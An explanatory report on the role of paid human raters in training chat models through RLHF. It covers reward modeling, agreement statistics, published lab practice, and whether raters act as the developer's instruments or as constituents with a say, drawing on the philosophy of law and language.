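# Raters in AI training: instruments of the developer or constituents with a say

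## How a rater's judgment becomes part of a model

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a program that a developer trains on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. It can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or turn down dangerous requests, so the developer trains it further in a second stage called post-training. Part of that stage relies on the judgments of hired people, who read a request and two or more model answers and mark which answer is better. Papers call these people annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. In this report, a "rater" is anyone a developer pays to compare, score or correct model outputs for training.

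Raters follow guidelines, which consist of the developer's written instructions, examples and any later clarifications. One view is that raters only carry out those instructions, while another is that their own judgment shapes the system enough to give them some claim to be heard. The disagreement is about who counts as a principal, a party whose wishes an AI system ought to serve. Much of it depends on how training works, because a rater's choice passes through several stages before it affects anything a user sees.

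### One comparison, from prompt to chat model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. Raters rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second program that can score any output. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model until it tends to produce outputs that score well.

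*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It is four years old, and laboratories have changed a good deal since, but it is still useful because it describes a working pipeline with unusual openness. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The contractors first wrote example answers, which OpenAI used for an initial round of training. Then they ranked answers written by the model.

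In an invented case, a user writes that his 78-year-old father takes a blood thinner and has a headache, and asks whether ibuprofen is all right. Answer A warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, names paracetamol as the usual alternative and suggests calling the pharmacist. Answer B gives the same warning more gently and at greater length, then sends the user to a doctor without naming an alternative. The guidelines in this case tell the rater to favor the more helpful answer and mark down harmful advice. A is more helpful, but the rater has to decide whether a chat model is giving harmful advice when it names a drug for a patient it cannot examine, and this rater picks A.

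The InstructGPT contractors had some help with choices like this. The researchers asked them to infer what the user wanted, skip the item if the task was very unclear, and consider truthfulness and possible harm, relying on the instructions and "their best judgment". They could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. When aims conflicted, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user first while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor could therefore judge the ibuprofen pair one way in the first phase and the other way in the second while following instructions both times.

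Each contractor saw between four and nine answers to a prompt and ranked them. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a modest amount of reading yields a lot of data. OpenAI used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, a language model whose last layer had been replaced so that it produced a single number instead of words.

At that point the raters' part in training was over. For the reinforcement learning, OpenAI used about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. The chat model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting behavior. The contractors' judgments about headaches and blood thinners reached the chat model through the reward model, which had learned a pattern from their rankings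 and applied it to cases they had never seen.

A model can learn a broader pattern than anyone intended. InstructGPT often hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own guidelines were the cause. They had told the contractors to reward epistemic humility, so the contractors may have tended to reward answers that hedged, and the reward model may have picked this up. This is a conjecture, since they did not repeat the experiment without the instruction, but it illustrates how a phrase in the guidelines could shape a model's answers.

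### The Bradley–Terry model

A rater's choice is a bare fact: A over B. To get from many such facts to a score for each answer, developers usually rely on a formula from the 1950s, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

P is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers to this prompt. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any number t into a value between 0 and 1. A score difference of zero becomes 0.5, a large positive difference comes close to 1, and a large negative one comes close to 0. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the same formula from a more intuitive starting point. It gives each answer a positive "strength" and defines A's chance of winning as A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each answer's strength is e raised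 to the power of its score r, the sigmoid form follows.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 69% of the time. The rater chose A, so training moves the scores slightly further apart. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, here about 0.37. If the rater had chosen B, the penalty would have been about 1.17, and the correction would have pushed the scores together more than twice as strongly. Training fits the reward model by repeating these small corrections over the whole dataset.

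The prediction depends only on the difference between two scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction as any other pair 0.8 apart. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and a score means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point by hand, and chose it so that the answers the contractors wrote scored 0 on average.

The formula also allows for disagreement, but only by counting how many raters chose each answer. If ten raters see the ibuprofen pair and seven choose A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is the logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85. The difference is the same whether the three dissenters were tired and clicked at random or were nurses who think that a chat model should never name a drug. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement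 about values among the things that real labels reflect. It recommends the Bradley–Terry model because its loss function is simple, and does not claim that the model captures all of these factors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that pooling many people's comparisons produces a single score, not a neutral "human preference", and that the content of this score depends on which comparisons the developer sampled, how it modeled the labels and which loss function it chose.

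To save money, OpenAI had most InstructGPT comparisons labeled by just one contractor each. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats comparison labels as samples from a population's preferences. This is a reasonable way to set up the mathematics, but a single label doesn't show whether other raters would have disagreed, so the reward model can only estimate their votes from similar pairs.

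Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which requires no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO trains the chat model directly on pairs of answers that a rater has compared, making the answer the rater chose more probable relative to the one they rejected.

### Gold labels, raw agreement and kappa

Coyne describes two common ways developers check whether raters are doing the job properly. The first is to test how often raters reproduce gold labels, which are labels set by the developer's own staff. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar when hiring raters, taking into account how often candidates agreed with the researchers on a labeling task. Agreement with a gold label shows whether a rater has understood the guidelines if they settle the item, and whether the rater leans the same way as the staff if they leave it open.

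The second check compares raters with one another. Raw agreement is the percentage of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to compute and easy to overrate, because two people will agree on many items by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the two raters would match if each kept to their usual proportion of labels but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than luck would produce. Suppose two raters each mark the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe:

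| | Second rater: safe | Second rater: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: safe | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| First rater: unsafe | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 70 of 100 answers, calling 65 safe and 5 unsafe, so raw agreement is 70%. But each says "safe" 80% of the time, so they would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68%, by chance. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, which means they agree barely more often than two raters who each said "safe" 80% of the time at random. Of the 35 answers that at least one rater called unsafe, both called only five unsafe.

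The same 70% agreement looks better when the two labels are equally common, as they should be in a comparison between A and B if the developer shuffles the order. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is 0.4. But two raters would also reach 70% if they truly agreed on 40 of every 100 pairs and chose at random on the other 60, matching by accident on half of those. The same caution applies to the roughly 73% that Ouyang and colleagues reported for their contractors. Neither raw agreement nor kappa distinguishes carelessness from a case in which both raters read the guidelines closely and found no answer there.

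### Where human judgment enters training in 2025 and 2026

Preference labels can now also come from another AI model or from a verifier, such as a program that runs code and checks the result. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a type of document the European Union's AI Act requires, lists three earlier OpenAI models as sources of synthetic training data. People matter most where no automatic check exists. In those areas, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the two dominant forms of supervision are preference comparisons and rubrics, or lists of criteria for scoring an answer.

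Developers still use preference comparisons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical and safety document released with the model in July 2026, reports that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the materials for post-training, and Google's EU summary for Gemini (2026) uses the same phrase. Human signals can also come from users. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Opus 5, states that the company used preference data during reinforcement learning, and separately that it may train on the chats of users who press a feedback button or otherwise allow it.

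With a rubric, the human judgment comes earlier. HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, uses rubrics in which physicians wrote the criteria and each criterion has a weight. For the ibuprofen question, a physician might award five points for the warning about bleeding and three for naming a safer painkiller. A grader, usually another AI model, checks each answer against the list and adds up the points, giving eight to answer A and five to answer B, neither of which the physician has read. *Rubricon* (2026), a study of machine-written rubrics, used HealthBench in post-training experiments as well as for testing, so a doctor's rubric can easily become a training signal. It is harder to establish how much the large laboratories train on rubrics from experts. OpenAI reports that it worked with "experienced professionals" to create data representing real knowledge work, but it does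 not specify whether they wrote rubrics, sample answers or something else.

Safety labels are a third way a rater's judgment enters a model. The rater judges a single answer and marks whether it contains problems such as harmful advice or an insult to a protected group. The InstructGPT contractors answered yes-or-no questions of this type, mostly for evaluation. Anthropic lists safety evaluation among the ways its workers help improve its models, but does not explain whether the labels are used directly in training or only guide the staff who decide what to fix.

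Human judgments are also used to check the machines that now do much of the grading. *Rubricon* tests its automatic rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers for which a person had already recorded a preference, and it counts against a rubric if the rejected answer gets the higher score. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a rubric-writing model, using human preferences between long research reports as the reward. General rubrics that people had written in advance picked the preferred report at a rate close to chance, whereas the trained model, which wrote a new rubric for each question, picked it about 65% of the time. Both are research projects, and neither of the EU summaries for Astra and Opus 5 describes how people check the developer's AI graders, though it would be surprising if nobody did.

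Developers typically disclose little about the raters who help train their models. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning and "specific guidelines and model policies" for the model, but doesn't mention human raters. Anthropic's section on crowd workers covers pay and working conditions. Its EU summary confirms the use of preference data but doesn't identify who supplied the preferences. When Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) asked Google how it acquires data, Google replied that it uses most of the usual industry methods. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* scores that answer 0, with the remark "Not disclosed".

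Outsiders could largely settle how much raters matter if they knew how many there are, how the developer picks them, how many judge the same item, and what share of the final training signal comes from them rather than from an AI grader. The largest gap is the guidelines raters follow. Ouyang and colleagues put their instructions to labelers in an appendix, where anyone can compare them with the resulting model. Most guidelines in use today are unpublished, so outsiders have to reason from older papers, open datasets and the few public sets of instructions.

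When the guidelines don't cover a case, who decides, the developer who wrote them or the rater comparing two answers? Does the answer affect whom the system serves?

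## The two views, and three roles a rater can have

On the instrument view, a rater who faces a choice the guidelines don't settle makes it on the developer's behalf, and the developer remains the model's sole principal. On the constituent view, the choice is partly the rater's own, and raters shape the model enough, or in such a way, that they belong among the people it answers to. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper in 2022 that lends support to one of these views. Methods may have changed since, but both teams stated whose judgment they wanted.

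### The case for the instrument view

Ouyang and colleagues wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's preferences. They said this was because they wrote the contractors' instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, where each answer served as a further guideline.

Raters make most choices without raising them in a chat room, but the instrument view can cover those as well. A restaurant owner who tells the cook to season the soup to taste relies on the cook's palate, but the soup is still the owner's. The owner hired the cook, can send the soup back, and will take the blame if a customer falls ill. A developer who asks raters to use their best judgment is in much the same position, since it hired them, can discard any label it dislikes, and decides whether to release the model.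 The instrument view can therefore accept that raters make choices of their own, as long as they do so with authority that the developer has delegated and can withdraw.

The InstructGPT paper supports this view less than the quotation suggests. Ouyang and colleagues listed several influences on what the model learned, and they put the contractors ahead of themselves because the contractors directly produced the training data. They also listed OpenAI's customers, whose prompts determined what the training covered, but who did not represent everyone the model might affect. The passage describes where the preferences in the data came from, but Ouyang and colleagues declined to claim that researchers, contractors or customers were the right source.

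### The case for the constituent view

Anthropic's researchers took a looser approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). In one task, they asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful of two answers. In another, they asked them to provoke the model and pick the more harmful answer. They mostly let the crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" "as they see fit". They selected people for the quality and variety of their conversations with the model rather than for agreeing with the staff. When they later compared labels, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

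*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a question of who holds "interpretative authority". The developer keeps that authority if it writes detailed definitions, which the paper calls the prescriptive approach. In the descriptive approach, the developer leaves the words undefined and so passes the authority to the raters. The paper uses the Anthropic work as an example of the descriptive approach.

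The contrast with OpenAI is one of degree, though. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, linked to longer instructions with examples, and discussed difficult cases on Slack with a regular group of about 30. Kirk and colleagues point out that even detailed guidelines don't remove all disagreement, so OpenAI's contractors must have done some interpreting too.

A supporter of the constituent view can build on this. If the developer has not decided whether naming a painkiller is harmful, and a rater decides that it isn't, the model learns the rater's view of harm. The developer can adopt that view afterwards, as the restaurant owner adopts the cook's seasoning. But unlike the seasoning, the question of harm affects many people who never chose the developer. It is hard to see why a few researchers should have a better claim to settle it than anyone else. Even the InstructGPT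 paper suggests that when a text would disproportionately affect a minority group, a developer might want to give more weight to raters who belong to that group.

Bai and colleagues considered the crowdworkers' common sense good enough for testing a training technique, but did not conclude that crowdworkers deserve a say. They wrote that they had avoided the question of how a deployed model should behave. They thought researchers should not answer that question alone, but they suggested an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise, governed so that more of society could influence the data. At one point roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, so it is hard to treat them as a stand-in for the public.

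### Extension, evidence and authority

The remark about minority raters has two possible justifications. Members of the group may know better what harms them, or they may have a right to be heard about it even if they don't. Coyne distinguishes both reasons for listening to raters from wanting them to imitate the staff, which makes three roles.

In the role he calls extension, raters answer as the designers would in cases the designers have no time to judge. Designers who disagree with a label then have no reason to keep it. In the evidence role, raters tell the designers something they may not know. It could be a plain fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a fact about other people, such as whether most users would find a joke offensive. Designers make a mistake if they ignore good evidence, but they may overrule a rater when they have better evidence. In the authority role, the raters'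 judgment gives the designers a reason to act on that judgment because of who the raters are or whom they represent, even if the designers still think it is wrong.

A developer could ask a nurse about the ibuprofen case in each of these roles. It could ask her which answer its safety team would prefer, whether naming paracetamol would put this patient at risk, and whether a chat model should name drugs for people it cannot examine. She might reply "B", "no" and "yes". If the safety team then announced that it preferred A, her first reply would be useless, but the other two would be as useful as before.

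Raters rarely have authority in this sense. Coyne finds it implausible that a single rater has it just by being a rater. He suggests that a group of raters could acquire it if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agreed, at least implicitly, to let them decide. He compares such a group to a small legislature. Governments create independent agencies with the power to supervise the government itself, so the fact that a company hired the raters and wrote their task need not prevent them from binding it.

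Each role calls for a different way of organizing the work. Coyne's recommendations come to roughly this:

| | Extension | Evidence about a fact | Evidence about community views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting raters | People likely to judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who read public opinion well | A random, representative sample |
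| Instructing them | "Which best fits company policy?" | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" |
| Checking them | Gold labels, agreement between raters | Agreement between raters | Neither | Neither |
| Aggregating labels | A simple majority, with dissent as noise | Usually a simple majority | Percentages, not just the winner | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

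The roles differ most clearly when raters disagree. Suppose seven of ten raters prefer answer A. If their job is to extend the staff's judgment, the other three have probably misjudged what the staff would say, and the developer can record A.

Taking the majority view also makes sense when raters' judgments serve as evidence about a fact, as the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed. If each rater is right 60% of the time and all judge independently, a majority of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

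If the ten raters are evidence of what the community thinks, the seven-to-three split is the finding, and recording only A would lose it. If they have authority, the developer needs to argue that its way of resolving the split is fair. Majority rule is most appealing when people vote on many questions and those who lose one vote can win another, so a minority that always loses may have a case for extra weight.

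OpenAI's habit of collecting a single label for most comparisons suits extension well enough, but not the study of community views.

### Which roles a developer can combine

Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent". Raters can have authority only if they judge independently of the developer. A developer that wants extension ordinarily takes away that independence by selecting raters who agree with its staff, training them on worked examples and overruling them when they stray.

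Suppose a representative panel has 1,000 people, and 600 think a chat model should be allowed to name a painkiller while 400 think it shouldn't. The developer's staff agree with the 600. If they screen the panel for agreement with their own labels and this removes half of the 400, the vote becomes 600 to 200. Support rises from 60% to 75%, though nobody has changed their mind, and the panel no longer represents the public on the question the developer wanted it to decide.

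"Flatly" may be a little strong for worked examples. A judge can explain to a jury what negligence means without telling it whether the defendant was negligent, and a developer could use examples to explain a question without supplying the answer. Coyne accepts that authority has limits, since a verdict about harm counts only if it is a reasonable view of harm. But the developer has to set those limits in advance. If it discards verdicts it dislikes after seeing them, it has gone back to extension. The developer can also keep the roles apart by using them for different questions, as Coyne recommends.

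Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, because matching what the staff believe is a different goal from matching what is true. They stop conflicting when the staff want to get the facts right or to follow the community's standards. For example, a developer with no opinion about blood thinners may want the pharmacology to be correct, and then it should hire pharmacists rather than people who think like its staff.

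This exception is useful to the instrument view. Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "harmless" for themselves, but it may have wanted them to, in which case they were still serving its purpose. Coyne classifies the project as evidence, not authority. The paper supports this classification, since Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, more tightly checked dataset.

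The roles of evidence and authority are the easiest to combine. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who compares political representatives to juries. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because courts pick jurors at random.

### Self-defeat, fragmentation and misattribution

Developers seldom state which role they have in mind, and Coyne describes three things that can go wrong as a result.

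Self-defeat occurs when parts of the process work against each other. Anthropic relied on its crowdworkers' own judgment but discussed hard cases with them on Slack, which mixed in the staff's judgment. Condorcet's argument depends on raters judging independently. Raters who have settled a case together no longer do, so ten matching labels from them may provide little more evidence than one.

Coyne also faults OpenAI for asking applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. He thinks this treats contractors as informants when OpenAI otherwise wanted imitators. This criticism seems less fair, because Ouyang and colleagues wanted contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. The question therefore looks like a case of Coyne's own exception, in which the designers want raters to track something beyond the designers themselves.

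Fragmentation occurs when raters cannot tell whose standard to apply. Some imitate the company, some follow their conscience, some guess at public opinion, and the reward model learns from the mixture. Coyne's example is OpenAI's instruction to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The surrounding text explains all three words but doesn't remove the problem. For InstructGPT's final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues gave contractors a rule for weighing helpfulness against harm, which reads like company policy. For borderline cases, they told contractors to ask which answer they would rather receive from an assistant, which is a question about the contractor's own taste, and then to use their best judgment.

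Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why raters so often disagree, but he doesn't test this. When OpenAI surveyed its contractors, all 19 who replied agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. This is slight evidence against his suggestion, but it doesn't refute it, because each contractor could have been clear about a different standard.

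Misattribution occurs when a developer's public account of its raters doesn't match what it does with them. For instance, a company might announce that a representative public panel decided how its model handles politics, while its staff quietly corrected the panel's labels. The company would then appear to share responsibility for the result while keeping all the control.

### Contributors and constituents

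The debate about raters tends to confuse whether a rater affected the model with whether the rater has standing to influence it. A rater is a contributor if different judgments from the rater would have produced a different model, and a constituent if the developer has reason to respect the rater's judgment because of who the rater is or represents.

Suppose a rater paid a fixed sum per comparison rushes and always picks the longer answer. He labels 5,000 pairs, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the chat model becomes long-winded with everyone. As a contributor, he has probably changed the model more than his careful colleagues have. But he isn't a constituent, because the developer has no reason to respect choices it needs to correct for.

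Conversely, someone can be a constituent without affecting the outcome. Suppose a developer has promised to follow the vote of a representative panel of 100 people, and one member is on the losing side of a 70 to 30 vote. The result would have been the same without her, but she is a constituent because the developer would have wronged her by not counting her vote.

Evidence that raters change a model therefore cannot show by itself that they deserve a say in it. The evidence is still relevant because the constituent view starts from the premise that the model contains the raters' own judgment. If a developer could replace every rater and get the same model, that premise would be doubtful. The kind of judgment raters contribute also matters. A considered view about when a machine should give medical advice might entitle a rater to be heard, but a habit of picking long answers does not.

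### Three tests

A developer can test whether raters are contributors by hiring different people and keeping the guidelines, prompts and training method the same. If the labels hardly change, the guidelines or widely shared common sense mostly determined them.

Ouyang and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They hired additional contractors who had produced no training data and had not gone through the screening, and found that they preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. But InstructGPT was so much better at following instructions that any other result would have been surprising.

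A second experiment is more informative. The researchers divided their training contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of contractors in the group left out. The gap of about three points suggests that personal quirks had little effect. But the same researchers had screened and instructed all of these contractors, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a team from another country or profession would have chosen.

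Another test is to change the guidelines and keep the same raters. If the labels change with them, the developer controls at least what the guidelines cover. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that how different instructions affect the labels, and then the model, needed more study.

The two tests work best together. Suppose a team of nurses and a team of office workers each judge 100 pairs like the ibuprofen pair, and the guidelines only ask them to avoid harm. The nurses choose the answer that names a drug 75 times, and the office workers 45 times. The developer then adds a sentence saying that a chat model may name a common painkiller, and the figures become 94 and 91, reducing the difference between the teams from 30 to 3. These numbers are invented, but real results like them could be used to support either view. Supporters of the instrument view could stress that the developer regained control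 of the decision by adding one sentence. Supporters of the constituent view could reply that until then the decision had rested with whichever team the developer happened to hire, and that raters still decide the many other questions the guidelines don't address.

Neither experiment addresses raters' standing, which depends on who can overrule whom. This includes whose label goes into the training data when a rater and a staff member disagree, whether staff have to give a reason, and whether raters can appeal or get the guidelines changed. A developer that has bound itself to accept a panel's verdict has given that panel authority. If staff can discard labels at will, the developer is treating its raters as an extension of itself, whatever it tells the public.

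This last test shows what standing raters have in practice, which may differ from what they ought to have. A government that ignores an election result doesn't prove that its citizens had no right to vote. Coyne thinks raters probably need the developer's consent before they can have authority over it, but then a developer could avoid owing them a hearing by never consenting. Anyone who believes that raters are already constituents at companies that have promised them nothing has to explain their standing without relying on the developer's consent.

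## Why written guidelines cannot settle every case

The constituent view depends on raters deciding something the developer has left undecided. If a developer could write guidelines that settled every comparison in advance, raters could add nothing of their own except mistakes. Philosophers of language and law have argued since the 1940s that nobody can write such rules on any subject. The legal philosophers, who were thinking of judges, disagreed about how much freedom this leaves the person applying the rules.

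### Open texture

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if there could be a thing for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat next door that later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. English speakers have never had to decide whether such an animal is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, so their use of "cat" doesn't settle the question.

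Waismann thought the same of "gold", although chemists could identify gold precisely by its spectrum. A substance might pass every chemical test for gold and still emit a new kind of radiation. This open texture differs from vagueness, which Waismann illustrated with "heap" and "pink", words that people use inconsistently. A sharper definition can deal with vagueness, as when people agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 meters. But no definition removes open texture, because nobody knows in advance what the next doubt will be about.

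Shapiro and Roberts take a less fanciful example, the word "mother", from a dictionary of philosophy. Speakers presupposed that the woman who supplied the egg also carried the child, and they had little trouble with the word until technology allowed two women to split these roles. Guidelines for raters contain presuppositions too. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors that a harmless output does not give bad real-world advice, which assumes that the model gives advice and a person acts on it. It is unclear whether a model that cancels a patient's appointment by itself has given bad advice.

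Some philosophers think Waismann chose a poor example in gold, since scientists can discover what gold really is and so where the word stops applying. That objection doesn't carry over to "helpful" and "harmful", because scientists won't discover where those words stop applying. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes a different criticism, that Waismann does not properly separate cases that nothing settles from cases in which people merely cannot tell. A rater has to pick an answer in both kinds of case, but the distinction affects whether the rater is deciding the answer or trying to find one that already exists.

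### Vehicles in the park

The best-known legal example of the problem comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) considers a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. Logic shows only what follows once somebody has classified the roller skates, so in the penumbra "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether the rule applies.

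Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) explains, in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, why better drafting would not solve this. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and this "relative ignorance of fact" produces a "relative indeterminacy of aim". Lawmakers who ban vehicles from a park have chosen quiet over cars, but they have not decided whether quiet matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because the question never occurred to them. When it comes up, they have to weigh the two, and doing so makes their aim more definite.

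The instrument view has difficulty with cases where the developer has not yet formed a judgment for raters to carry out. A developer that tells raters to avoid harmful advice has ruled out recipes for poison, but it may not have decided whether a chat model should name a painkiller for a man on blood thinners. If a rater asks, the staff may have to form an opinion before they can answer.

Hart did not regret that rules leave some cases open. A lawmaker can leave less to choice by fixing a word's meaning in advance, but that means deciding future cases without knowing what they will involve. The article *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* argues that this was his main point, and that he was recommending a way of applying rules rather than drawing a conclusion from the nature of language. If so, rule-makers partly control how many cases their rules leave open. For example, a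 developer could forbid chat models to name any drug. Raters would then have less to decide, but some patients would get worse answers.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected that Hart treated interpretation as deciding what single words mean. His counterexample was a working truck used as a war memorial. Schauer (2008) points out in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller was attacking Hart's core of clear cases. A truck is obviously a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule excluded this one without asking what the rule was for.

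The same thing can happen to a rater. OpenAI listed "not generating abusive, threatening, or offensive language" among its examples of harmless behavior. Suppose a woman asks for a translation of a threatening letter so she can take it to the police. An accurate translation plainly contains threatening language, yet it is hard to believe that OpenAI wanted raters to mark it down. Fuller's objection doesn't necessarily give the rater more freedom, though, because when the purpose of an instruction is obvious, it can bind a rater as firmly as the words would.

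### Whether a rule fixes its own application

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises a more radical doubt. A teacher trains a pupil to write a series by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher cannot prove him wrong by pointing to the earlier numbers, since they fit both versions of the rule. The teacher can explain the rule in words, but the pupil might understand the words differently too.

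Saul Kripke turned this into a puzzle about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke defines an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum she has done fits "plus" and "quus" equally well. Kripke asks what makes it true that she meant plus all along, so that 68 + 57 should be 125 and not 5. Her past answers don't, and neither does a rule in her head for interpreting "plus", because that rule would need interpreting too. Her habits don't either, since people also make mistakes out of habit. Kripke reads Wittgenstein as saying that no fact about her alone settles it, and that other people count her as adding because her answers agree with theirs.

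Philosophers still dispute whether this was Wittgenstein's view. He also wrote that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, which suggests that he wanted to stop the regress rather than accept it.

A supporter of the constituent view shouldn't rely on Kripke's puzzle, because it applies to addition as much as to "harmful". If it showed that raters decide what a developer's guidelines mean, it would also show that cashiers decide what arithmetic is. The puzzle would also undermine the developer's understanding of its own guidelines and the raters' understanding of their own opinions.

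Clear cases depend on people who already judge alike. Hart described plain cases as the familiar ones in which people generally agree on whether a word applies. Of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Retired people in Poland reading the same instructions might not have found the same cases clear.

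### One instruction, three cases

Guidelines can fail to settle a case because a word is vague, two instructions conflict, or no instruction covers the matter. These problems need different remedies, and a single rule can have all three.

OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluations of InstructGPT contain such a rule. In most cases, raters should rank the more truthful and harmless output above the more helpful one. The more helpful output wins only if it is "much more helpful", is "only slightly less truthful / harmless", and answers a task that does not seem to be in a "high stakes domain". The examples given are loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice, followed by "etc."

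The rule settles some cases clearly. Suppose the man whose father takes a blood thinner gets two new answers to his question about ibuprofen. One says it is perfectly safe and adds a convenient dosing schedule, while the other warns of bleeding and refers him to a doctor. The first answer is false and could put the father in hospital. A rater might think the schedule makes it more helpful, but the exception for helpful answers does not cover requests for medical advice, so the rater must rank the warning higher.

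The rule is less decisive when a tenant asks for an email to a landlord who has kept her deposit. Answer A is a complete, firm email, but its deadline for returning the money is wrong by a few days. Answer B is a rough outline that tells her to look up the deadline herself. Suppose the rater is sure that A is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful. Then B ranks higher if the task counts as legal advice, and A ranks higher if it is ordinary letter-writing. The instructions don't define legal advice or how far the "etc." extends the list of examples. A rater can compare the email with the listed examples, as Hart's judge would compare a toy car with a real one, and ask whether enough is at stake. But the stakes are lower for a deposit than for a loan, though still real, and the rule depends only on how the task seems to the rater.

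Even when every word of the instructions is clear, they may not settle a case where two principles conflict. For example, a user wants a one-paragraph summary of a speech in which a politician called immigrants from a certain country thieves. Answer A reports the accusation, while Answer B says that the politician expressed concerns about immigration. A is more accurate, but B is less likely to spread an insult against a group. The instructions rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, but they don't rank the two against each other.

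The instructions do include a tie-breaker for outputs that are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. The rater should mark down the one more likely to harm an "end user", defined as the people whom the task will affect most in the real world. Here the answer depends on who those people are, since B misleads the person who wanted to know what was in the speech, while A might harm the immigrants. If the rater cannot tell, the outputs count as tied. But someone has to judge whether the case is unclear enough for a tie, and a rater who feels sure about who is most affected will never apply that rule.

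The published part of the instructions does not cover smaller matters, such as whether an answer should use bullet points. OpenAI's advice for borderline cases leaves these to the rater's own taste, so a rater who likes bullet points can choose them and still be following that advice.

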